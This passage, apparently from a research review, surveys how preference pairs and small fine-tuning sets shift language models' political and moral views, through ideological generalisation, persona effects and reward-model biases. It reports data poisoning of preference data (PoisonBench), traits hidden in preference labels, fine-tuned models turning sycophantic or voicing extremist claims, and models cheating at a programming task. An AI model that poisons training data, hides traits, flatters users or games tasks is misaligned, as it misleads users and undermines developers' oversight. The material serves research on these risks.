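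Even after training on 28,170 pairs, these models disagreed with their group's most common answer on most of the disputed questions. Their answers matched Democrats' better than Republicans' at the start, and the match with Democrats also improved more. Weeber and colleagues, by contrast, found a stronger shift to the right, which they attributed to models having less room to move left. They measured distance moved along a scale rather than agreement with a group's most common answer, and the two studies don't support a general rule about which side's views are easier to teach a model.

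Zhao and colleagues also tested whether training on political preference pairs changed how models respond to people describing personal conflicts, an effect that a stance score would miss. They gave the models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The posts gave little or no indication of the writer's politics. Models trained on Democrats' answers became more inclined to affirm the writer, and those trained on Republicans' answers became less inclined to do so, by about the same amount. The decrease appeared in all four models and the increase in three. Zhao and colleagues caution that this may reflect learned views on matters such as family obligations more than a tendency to please.

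### How many pairs it takes

The best evidence on how the number of preference pairs affects a model comes from everyday morality. *Histoires Morales* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) used 12,000 short stories, each with a moral and an immoral ending. In one, a young man out with friends sees that his parents are calling. He either answers and promises to ring back, or ignores them and goes to the bar. The researchers used DPO to train Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 8, 84, 840 or 8,400 pairs of endings, marking the moral ending as preferred in some runs and the immoral one in others. They ran each version five times and tested the trained models on 3,500 other stories.

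Training on 84 pairs already had a visible effect. With 840, the model almost always favoured whichever kind of ending it was trained to prefer, so most of the remaining 7,560 pairs were unnecessary. Training on English shifted the model's preferences slightly more than training on French.

A few hundred pairs were enough here partly because of how the study defines a preference. A model "prefers" an ending if it assigns that text a higher probability, and it never has to write or choose anything. By this measure, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral favoured the moral ending in 46 per cent of the English stories. When the researchers asked it which action to take, it picked the moral one in more than 90 per cent. The probability measure therefore starts near an even split, where a small change to the model can reverse its preference in many stories. The stories also share one format,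 and nearly all the French annotators accepted the norms behind them. On abortion, by contrast, a model would have to generalise across many kinds of question and overcome a tendency to stay neutral.

Other experiments suggest that the number of pairs matters less than their content and variety. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether 65, 97 or 325 pairs could improve a small model's sonnets after fine-tuning. The gains were negligible, and the largest set, which reused only 65 prompts, produced none. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) trained a model to detect polarising texts. Increasing the pairs from 330 to 721 made the model flag more texts, both rightly and wrongly. The number of polarising texts it missed fell from 132 to 64, but false alarms rose from 155 to 274 and overall accuracy fell. The smaller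 set was a filtered version of the larger one, so the sets differed in quality as well as size.

A developer's dataset mixes a few relevant pairs with many irrelevant ones, so the share of relevant pairs may matter as well as their number. *PoisonBench* (2024) studied this by planting altered pairs, such as ones whose chosen answer mentions Tesla, in ordinary preference data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the effect had a log-linear relation to the share of altered pairs, and that even small amounts caused noticeable changes.

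The most useful test of moderate numbers of preference pairs on larger models is in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a follow-up to *Value Drifts*. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues searched six public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Community Alignment, for pairs in which one answer clearly fitted a particular value better than the other. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and found 4,000 suitable pairs for each of 49 of them. Training on a value's 4,000 pairs with DPO consistently moved models of 7 to 32 billion parameters towards that value.

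Ordinary datasets therefore contain value gaps, but they are scattered among pairs about other things. Selecting a few thousand of the pairs with such gaps is enough to teach a model a value. However, the values tested were traits such as honesty and consideration for third parties, and no one has shown that the same datasets contain 4,000 pairs with opposed answers on abortion. Training on one value also changed how well the models followed others. Similarity in the wording of the values' descriptions predicted almost none of these effects, with a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the best measures based on the models' internal activity.

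None of these studies varies the number of preference pairs about a political question and then examines what the model writes. *Value Drifts* used an average of about 860 opposed pairs per topic, close to the number that was nearly sufficient in *Histoires Morales*, but it didn't try fewer. Until a study tests different numbers of pairs, a few hundred to a few thousand clearly opposed pairs is a reasonable guess at how many are enough for a small model, and there is no good basis for a narrower range.

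### A test on Gemini

Commercial models are far larger than those in *Value Drifts*, and their developers use private data and longer training. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal research update from Google DeepMind, gives some evidence on whether fine-tuning also dominates in commercial models. Josh Engels and colleagues applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and any other later stages.

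The two versions scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, on refusing harmful requests, on wrongly refusing harmless ones and on cheating at a programming task. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts. The team had expected them to differ. It warns against applying the finding to other companies' models and notes that the result may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

This result agrees with *Value Drifts* at a much larger scale, but it covers safety and doesn't measure political stances. Refusals are the closest link to political topics, because a model that refuses too readily may also decline to discuss abortion. The comparison also groups all the later training stages together, so it can't show what human preference pairs alone contributed, or what effect pairs chosen to contrast in values would have.

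A trait that arrives with fine-tuning also doesn't have to come from obvious examples. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

Fine-tuning data can also reflect earlier human preferences. GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's answers and a related OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, and OpenAI had trained both models with human feedback. When a Llama model learns from WildChat to stay neutral on immigration, it may be copying a habit that OpenAI's contractors rewarded years before. Researchers who start with the finished examples will attribute that habit to fine-tuning, even if it began with a person's choice between two answers.

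## Experiments in which a few hundred examples on other subjects shift political views

A slant in training data can affect a model's answers on subjects that aren't in the data. Researchers have fine-tuned models on economics, music or workplace advice and then asked them about criminal justice or abortion. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) calls the resulting shift in views ideological generalisation.

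Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, not from preference pairs, which teach only what separates the chosen answer from the rejected one. The experiments can therefore show that a slant learned on one subject spreads to others, but not that annotators' everyday choices contain enough slant to cause this spread. Pairs in which the two answers take different stances probably can cause it. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, for example, DPO on political survey answers changed how models responded to people's personal conflicts.

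### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 write a right-slanted, a left-slanted and a balanced answer to each. For a question about the best tax base, the right-slanted answer was to tax consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-slanted answer was to tax capital income and wealth, which the rich mostly hold. All three versions read like a dry textbook, and the instructions banned mention of political parties, politicians and partisan slogans. Every dataset passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data.

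The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the copies about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment, medicine and history before 1900. The original GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing). The original model's answers averaged about 0.58. Right-slanted training lowered the average by 0.186, to about 0.39, and left-slanted training raised it by 0.168, to about 0.75. Answers on all ten subjects moved in the expected direction. Answers about food, holidays and other everyday matters moved too, mostly by less, while answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing hardly changed.

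Smaller and more practical datasets had similar effects.

| Training answers | Number | Average shift (positive = left) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-slanted | 200 | −0.186 |
| Economics, left-slanted | 200 | +0.168 |
| Business and finance advice, right-slanted | 62 | −0.135 |
| Business and finance advice, left-slanted | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |
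| Explainers from right-leaning think tanks | 147 | −0.07 |
| Explainers from left-leaning think tanks | 92 | +0.11 |

The 62 business answers produced a shift about 75 per cent as large as the shift from the economics answers, and the 50 workplace answers produced 90 per cent of the leftward shift. But the workplace answers aren't politically neutral. One warns an employer that making everyone return to the office burdens carers and disabled staff, and another treats women's higher rate of leaving as proof of a systemic problem. Most readers would recognise the outlook, but how far it spreads is surprising. The business answers, on subjects like pricing and portfolio allocation, are a better example of data that a company might use without noticing a slant.

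People wrote the think-tank explainers, so the effect doesn't depend on AI-written text. But the explainers are openly political and overlap with some of the subjects tested, so they are a weaker test of how far a slant spreads.

Examples about musical taste also shifted political views. The researchers wrote 100 questions about music with Claude's help and gave each a right-coded answer, usually in favour of country, and a left-coded one, usually in favour of pop, indie or hip-hop. Averaging their results over the ten subjects gives shifts of about −0.22 for the right-coded answers and +0.15 for the left-coded ones. Six language models that were not shown the labels agreed with the researchers' left–right coding of these answers and other test material 92 per cent of the time. This shows that language models share the stereotype, which is what matters here, but not that people do. Some answers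 also express more than taste, such as a right-coded reply that recommends Johnny Cash for children, along with lyrics that "aren't filthy".

### Five examples in a prompt, and ordinary data in the mix

Graham and colleagues also tested how much of the shift they could produce without training. They put five of the economics examples in the original GPT-4.1's prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, this moved its answers most of the way to those of the fine-tuned models. On the ten other subjects, five left-slanted examples produced about three quarters of the fine-tuned model's shift, but five right-slanted examples produced almost none.

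The researchers conclude that prompting a model is an easy way to predict the direction in which fine-tuning will shift it, and that fine-tuning shifts it further. However, the fine-tuned models learned from 200 examples and the prompted model saw only five, so some of the difference may come from the number of examples rather than the method.

Mixing in ordinary data weakened the effect. When the researchers added 200 answers about programming and everyday tasks to the 200 economics answers, the left-slanted set kept about half of its effect and still shifted GPT-4.1's views on all ten subjects. The right-slanted set shifted the model's views on only two, the environment and science. The researchers suggest that dilution weakened the right-slanted data more because that data had to overcome GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left.

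A developer's real dataset would dilute a slant far more. If 1 to 4 per cent of comparisons concern politics, unrelated ones outnumber them by roughly 25 to 100 to one. Nobody has tested whether a slant spreads at that ratio. But if the slant comes from a style that annotators reward in every comparison, the non-political comparisons don't dilute it.

### What the balanced answers did

Any fine-tuning can change a model, so the slanted copies need to be compared with a copy trained the same way on balanced economics answers. The table shows how far each set of answers moved the model on several measures. Its first row comes from the researchers' more detailed results, which are averaged a little differently and give shifts of 0.20 in both directions.

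| Measure (positive = left) | Right-slanted | Balanced | Left-slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, written answers | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4.1, choice between two answers | −0.27 | −0.10 | +0.16 |
| GPT-4.1, OpinionsQA survey questions | −0.039 | −0.013 | +0.025 |
| Gemma 3, written answers | −0.039 | −0.060 | +0.087 |
| Gemma 3, choice between two answers | −0.179 | −0.065 | +0.069 |

The balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Graham and colleagues' explanation is that the model associates even balanced economics with the right. The slants moved GPT-4.1's written answers 0.15 to the right and 0.25 to the left when measured against the balanced copy instead of the original.

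For the second row, the researchers had the models choose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer, so no AI judge was involved. They also had three other models, two of them from other companies, rescore the written answers. Their scores agreed almost completely on which subjects moved and in which direction, but not on how far. In GPT-4o's scoring, for example, the shifts from the slanted answers were −0.14 and +0.24.

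OpinionsQA consists of 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. The score is the similarity of a model's answers to Democrats' answers minus their similarity to Republicans'. It was +0.047 for the original model, +0.008 after right-slanted training and +0.072 after left-slanted training. The score can never exceed the average distance between the two parties' own answers, so its range is narrower than 0 to 1. These changes therefore can't be compared directly with the much larger ones in the first row. The right-slanted model became more similar to Republicans without becoming less similar to Democrats, which a simple change of side would not produce.

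The results are weaker for Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. In written answers, the balanced data moved it further to the right than the right-slanted data did, so there is no sign that the rightward slant spread. The leftward slant did spread. When Gemma had to choose between two answers, right-slanted training had a clear effect, but the right-coded option apparently always came first. In the GPT-4.1 test, correcting for option order cut the rightward shift from 0.38 to 0.27.

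### Extreme answers

When asked leading questions, some of the fine-tuned models gave answers that the original GPT-4.1 would have resisted giving. Some trained on right-slanted answers about economics or music defended claims about innate racial differences or repeated antisemitic ideas, and some trained on left-slanted answers defended political violence. None of the training answers contained such views.

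Ideology explains only some of this. The researchers scored answers to 85 prompts about right-wing extremism from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. In the version with the most samples, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced copy 0.29 and the right-slanted copy 0.40, so the balanced copy's increase was more than half as large as the right-slanted copy's. On a matching set about left-wing extremism, the right-slanted copy scored 0.31, close to the left-slanted copy's 0.37 and well above the original's 0.11. Training on a few hundred confident answers seems to have weakened the model's tendency to push back on prompts of any political slant.

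In a related result, the tone of 100 answers about food safety made a copy of GPT-4.1 more sycophantic. The answers were factually correct, but Claude had written them in the tone of a wellness magazine. After training on them, the model's score for challenging users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

### Favourite sports teams

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, ran a similar experiment with a different outcome. Terry fine-tuned two copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one to name teams from coastal American states when asked for its favourite team and the other to name teams from the South. The datasets had 98 and 99 examples, all with the same question and an answer of a few words. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

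Both fine-tuned copies changed, but in much the same way. On nine preregistered questions, each with a scale from 0 to 9, the original model nearly always gave the same rating every time it answered a given question. The copies spread their ratings over several numbers. Both supported gun rights more than the original did, a conservative shift, but they also supported abortion more. Both often rated the US immigration enforcement agency 0, while the original rated it 5.

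Terry then asked the models to explain 50 instances of each unusual rating. Some explanations matched the rating, but many didn't. The coastal copy once explained its support for abortion with a sentence about anxiety and taco ingredients. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the Southern copy sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right and sometimes said it had meant to answer 9.

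Terry suggests two explanations. The original model usually declined to give opinions, and the training consisted entirely of opinions, so the copies may have learned to voice opinions in general. Or the training may have damaged the models enough to make their ratings noisy. Either explanation would account for two copies changing alike after training on opposite teams.

### Scores that move whatever the content

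The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to +10. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets. Each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions, had one dataset of political text and one of neutral text. Across different prompt wordings and other settings, they collected 2,693 test results.

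Neutral text changed the scores about as often as political text did. In the published results for both axes combined, neutral datasets significantly shifted the score in 26 of 32 cases and political datasets in 24 of 32. The wording of the prompt often affected the scores too. Kamal and colleagues doubt that the test measures anything like political views in a language model, because a person's politics wouldn't change after reading scientific papers.

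This doesn't contradict Graham and colleagues' main result. Kamal and colleagues compared political text with neutral text, not left-slanted with right-slanted text, and counted significant changes without checking whether opposite slants moved the score in opposite directions. It does show, however, that a changed score means little without a control. Graham and colleagues used the same test as an extra check, and balanced economics examples moved GPT-4.1's economic score from −8.38 to −3.50, slightly further right than right-slanted ones did (−4.00). Without the balanced examples for comparison, the whole shift to −4.00 would have seemed to come from the slant.

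### Telling a change of views from looser answers

A model that chose its answers at random would score near the middle of a left–right scale. Most chat models start to the left of the middle, so any training that makes their answers more random will appear to move them to the right. This may explain part of the balanced data's effect. Gemma 3 went from 0.58 to 0.52 after balanced training and to 0.54 after right-slanted training, both still to the left of the 0.5 midpoint.

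Randomness can't move a model past the middle or push a left-leaning model further left. GPT-4.1 did pass the middle after right-slanted training, both in written answers (about 0.39) and in choices between two answers, where its share of left-coded choices fell from 70 to 42 per cent. Comparing copies trained on opposite slants is even more useful, because randomness should affect both copies alike. Terry's two copies moved together, while Graham and colleagues' copies moved apart.

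The training also changed how consistently the model answered. When Graham and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, the original GPT-4.1 changed its usual choice on 18 per cent of questions, the copy trained on left-slanted economics on 4 per cent, and the copy trained on right-slanted economics on 40 per cent. Left-slanted training therefore made the model's stances firmer, while right-slanted training moved them and made them less stable. Nearly all the copies scored within one percentage point of the original on a school mathematics test, so the instability doesn't come from a general loss of ability.

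Researchers can also remove broken answers before counting. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) had a judge model label each answer as showing the trained trait, not showing it, or degenerate (incoherent or badly repetitive). They discarded any test in which a quarter or more of the answers were degenerate. With a similar rule, Terry could have separated the coherent change in the sports models from the noise.

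### Preferences about everyday conversations

An informal experiment posted on an online forum used PRISM to test whether a model picks up annotators' politics from their choices on everyday subjects, which the studies above don't test. The experimenters kept only the unguided conversations, in which participants could talk about anything, and took about 600 preference pairs from participants in each of four countries, the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train four copies of a very small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, and compared each copy's answers to as many as 2,556 international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

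They found no reliable transfer of opinions. All four copies matched American and British opinion better than Chilean and Mexican opinion, and none had a statistically reliable advantage in matching its own country's opinion. The British copy even matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean copy. The American and British copies differed a little in style, with the American copy using more colons and the British copy more question marks, but a classifier trying to tell their writing apart was right only 53 per cent of the time.

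The experiment behind this null result is closer to ordinary practice than any other in this section, because it used real people's choices, real preference pairs and everyday subjects. The result fits the finding by Movva and colleagues that PRISM's candidate answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Choices between such answers give a model little evidence about an annotator's views on immigration. People within a country also disagree, so even a perfect record of their tastes might reveal little about national opinion.

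But the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect. The model was tiny, there were few pairs, and the experimenters accepted pairs whose ratings differed by as little as two points on PRISM's 100-point scale, which may not reflect a real preference. Training a larger model on tens of thousands of pairs from people who share a political outlook would be a much better test.

Other experiments show that preference labels can in principle carry a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters write sequences of numbers. They told a second copy of the model that it loved a certain animal, then labelled the sequence this instruction made most probable for that copy as chosen and the one it made least probable as rejected. After DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, the first model's liking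 for cats or lions moved in the intended direction, with a weaker effect for pandas. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a similar calculation to select 25,000 seemingly unrelated pairs from 740,000 ordinary ones. DPO on these pairs increased sycophancy or harmful behaviour more than DPO on a random subset.

Both experiments used a model's internal probabilities to choose pairs of answers that all pushed the same way. A human annotator can't compare answers that precisely, and nobody has shown that human choices about recipes or travel transmit political views. The results are more relevant to developers who let a model judge the answers, since that model's leanings could affect the labels even on neutral subjects.

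### Evolution in the style of Donald Trump

Another informal experiment changed the style of a text while trying to keep its subject. The experimenter took 848 excerpts from an old essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. A model that checked the rewrites for political bias labelled almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. GPT-4.1 nevertheless became significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test after fine-tuning on the rewrites. The shift was smaller when half the training excerpts were originals.

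The result relies on the test that Kamal and colleagues criticise. The experimenter trained another copy of the model on Wallace's original text, which controls for the effect of fine-tuning itself. But no copy was trained on a version rewritten in an equally emphatic style without Trump's associations, and a model trained to write in short, forceful sentences might agree or disagree more strongly with everything. A left-wing politician's style would be a useful comparison.

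### What kind of person would give these answers

The leading explanation for these shifts is that fine-tuning changes which kind of writer the model imitates. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many people, whose opinions tend to cluster. For example, someone who argues for lower taxes on capital is more likely than average to favour longer prison sentences. A model therefore predicts the next paragraph better if it picks up clues about the author. Researchers use the word "persona" for a consistent pattern of behaviour that the model imitates.

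A simple formula shows how this could let a few examples change many answers. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of what different personas $k$ would say:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},k)$$

Training could change what each persona says about tax, which would affect little else, or it could change the weights $P(k)$, which would affect every question on which the personas disagree. If two personas start out equally likely, and each training answer is twice as likely to come from the free-market persona, ten answers raise its odds to 1,024 to 1. Real training doesn't involve calculating these odds, but the example shows why 50 answers could be more than enough.

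The formula also suggests when preference pairs would have the same effect. A pair favours one persona over another only if the chosen answer is more typical of that persona than the rejected answer is. A choice between two economists' answers about tax is therefore strong evidence of political views, unlike a preference for the shorter of two recipes, which is almost no evidence at all.

Much of the evidence for personas comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers searched GPT-4o's internal signals for those that steered it most strongly towards such behaviour, and found a feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment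 with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening single features made normal models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of answers, and adjusting features in misaligned models restored nearly normal behaviour.

The spread of a persona also follows a regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject and tested them on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is how often the trait appears on the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ how often it appears on another, then approximately

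$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and α and β are numbers fitted to each pair of subjects (this β is not the penalty in DPO). Much the same line held across different models and training settings. For sycophancy, the two rates were almost equal, so a model that learned to flatter people who asked for legal advice flattered those who asked about money nearly as often. Unsafe advice spread less, and training only the last few layers reduced its spread further, but this didn't help with sycophancy.

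None of these persona studies trained models on political views, but some of Graham and colleagues' results fit the explanation. Training on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music moved GPT-4.1 to the right on personal relationships but slightly to the left on the environment. That mixture fits a particular type of person, such as a certain kind of professor, better than it fits a shift along a single left-right scale.

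Other results fit less well. When the researchers told the original model to be an economist who emphasises market efficiency, its tone changed more than its views. And when they asked the fine-tuned copies about physical directions, those trained on right-slanted economics chose right, clockwise or starboard about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original and about 41 per cent for the left-slanted copies. Free-market views give no reason to prefer a physical direction, so word association must explain at least this effect. Graham and colleagues say that the cause of ideological generalisation remains unknown.

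In a related explanation that does not require a persona, training on taxes changes neurons that also affect answers about crime, so the slant spreads. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for individual neurons that control political stance in models fine-tuned on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about six topics. According to Graham and colleagues, it found neurons that link stances across topics. Persona vectors might help to decide between the two explanations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes them as directions in a model's internal signals that correspond to personality traits. Developers can already use them to flag training examples likely to change a model's character.

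Rewards can also spread a trait. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, cite a case at OpenAI in which a chatbot rewarded for metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona began bringing up goblins under other personas. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned 120 models, each with a fixed instruction before every training example. The closer an instruction kept the model to its default persona, the more widely the trained behaviour spread to other instructions, with correlations of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. Annotators usually compare a chat model's answers in its default persona, so whatever they reward may be especially likely to spread. Nobody has tested this with political views or human preference pairs.

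If style alone can suggest a persona, annotators might also be shifting models' politics without choosing any political answers. The experimenter behind the Trump-style test suggested that AI models may tend to express left-wing views partly because they associate those views with certain writing styles that RLHF favours. A commenter on the forum objected that a model trained only to be eager, direct and knowledgeable would avoid politics. The commenter argued instead that most companies have deliberately trained their models never to say anything too right-leaning, including views well within the mainstream. A direct test would be to train a model on pairs of answers that take the same position but differ in style, and then check whether its stance on immigration changes.

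## Political and moral leanings measured in reward models and released models

The experiments so far changed the training data and measured the effect on the model. With released models, researchers have to measure a leaning and then try to infer its cause. Reward models are the best place to start because developers train them directly on preference pairs, although the pairs explain only part of the leaning.

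### What reward models inherit from pretraining

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reward model keeps from its base model, the language model its developers started from, after preference training. They used ten highly ranked public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, some of the same researchers had noticed that a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Llama, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

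For a more systematic test, they used a dictionary in which psychologists sort words into agency (individual goals, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "family"). Across 27 wordings of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for 27 prompts about the worst thing. Even so, the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words, 3.7 to 2.3 on average, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

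The underlying language models differ in the same way, even in their purely pretrained versions. To show this, Christian and colleagues borrowed the equation behind DPO. It gives the reward that would turn a reference model into a trained one, but nothing stops a researcher from applying it to two unrelated models:

$$r_{\text{Gemma}\to\text{Llama}}(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

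The analysis compared Llama 3 chat models with Gemma 2 chat models in pairs, weighting each word by its average probability in the two models so that words neither would use didn't dominate the result. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Finally, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. It was smaller when they trained on more pairs. From runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, they estimate that it takes about 100,000 or more to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama one even with the largest dataset. Two public reward models still differed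 greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method is designed to preserve part of the base model.

The same preference data can produce reward models with different values when the base models differ. A possible explanation is that a reward model can learn from a preference pair only what distinguishes the two answers. Annotators rarely compare one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, so the data does little to change the scores inherited from the base model. The same could easily be true of a contested topic on which a dataset has few or no pairs. However, Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers, not positions on immigration or abortion, so this is an extrapolation.

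### Reward models trained only on facts

An older result also suggests that annotators aren't the only source of a political lean. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic. Three public reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

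The researchers then trained 12 reward models without any human preferences, using three sizes of the Pythia model and four datasets of true and false statements. One dataset covered science questions and another covered facts from Wikipedia. Eleven of the 12 reward models gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements, even though the researchers had removed the few political examples from the training data. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions. On taxation, both the public reward models and the fact-trained ones gave higher scores to right-leaning statements.

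Fulay and colleagues tested whether false statements and right-wing statements share patterns of wording, such as more frequent negation. They trained a simple model that looked only at short sequences of words, and it reproduced the lean for just one of the four datasets. They did not identify the cause. Christian and colleagues attribute bias in reward models to pretraining, which is plausible here too, but they didn't repeat the experiment with political statements. GPT-3.5 may also have written one side's statements more persuasively, which could have contributed to the lean.

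If training on scientific facts can make a reward model lean left, a left lean in another reward model is weak evidence about its annotators' politics.

### Survey answers and cultural values

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven reward models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people's opinions much better than others overall, but ranking the groups by how well each model matched them gave a fairly similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, while groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked low.

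Two of these reward models, UltraRM and one from the OpenAssistant project, were also among the three in which Fulay and colleagues found a left lean, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results. Southerners aren't all conservative, and the way of converting scores may also matter. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, the conversion makes it look evenly divided, and it will best match whichever group is most divided. Some of the apparent agreement with certain groups could therefore reflect the lack of a clear preference. The reward models also date mostly from 2023, and Elle gathered most of the results in 2024.

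In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two trained reward models and four chat models acting as judges. They had GPT-4o write pairs of answers reflecting opposite positions on World Values Survey questions, then rewrite each answer in 16 styles so that they could vary values and style separately. All six systems favoured secular answers and, less strongly, answers reflecting self-expression values. They preferred answers that gave less importance to God, national pride and authority, but differed on abortion and homosexuality. Zhang and colleagues found the same combination of values in chat models' writing. Since the six systems come from several developers, no single preference dataset is likely to be responsible for the leanings they share.

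The systems also favoured style over values, by about 33 percentage points, when the researchers described a user's values and preferred style and each of the two answers matched only one. Even the best system chose correctly in only about 75 per cent of all comparisons when given the user's full profile, compared with more than 99 per cent when given only the relevant details. Elle found that telling older reward models which group to represent barely helped. A developer can't assume that one reward model will serve people with different values just because its instructions describe them.

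### Early claims about human feedback

The idea that human feedback moves released models to the left dates from 2022 and 2023. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained with human feedback expressed strong views associated with the left on subjects such as gun rights. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues created a collection of survey questions called OpinionQA and tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Elle and Graham and colleagues later used the same collection.

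The models without human feedback best matched people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models best matched people who were liberal, well educated and well off. Santurkar and colleagues noted that this group somewhat resembled the contractors in the InstructGPT paper, but warned against concluding that the contractors caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't published the data behind its products. The shift wasn't universal, since AI21's feedback-tuned model still resembled the untuned ones.

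Their scores also show that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, matched both liberals and very conservative people less well than the untuned davinci did, but the drop was smaller for liberals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score was 0.774 for davinci and 0.721 for text-davinci-003 with liberals, and 0.772 and 0.661 with very conservative people. The tuned model typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, although real Democrats are more divided. This resembles the amplification expected in theory when β is small.

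Comparing models before and after tuning is also difficult. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites recent work that found surveys couldn't measure bias in purely pretrained models, because their answers changed too much with the wording of the prompt. Although Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with other prompt formats, a pretrained model that seems moderate may just be answering inconsistently.

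### Measurements of recent models

Companies now publish their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political slant
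- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

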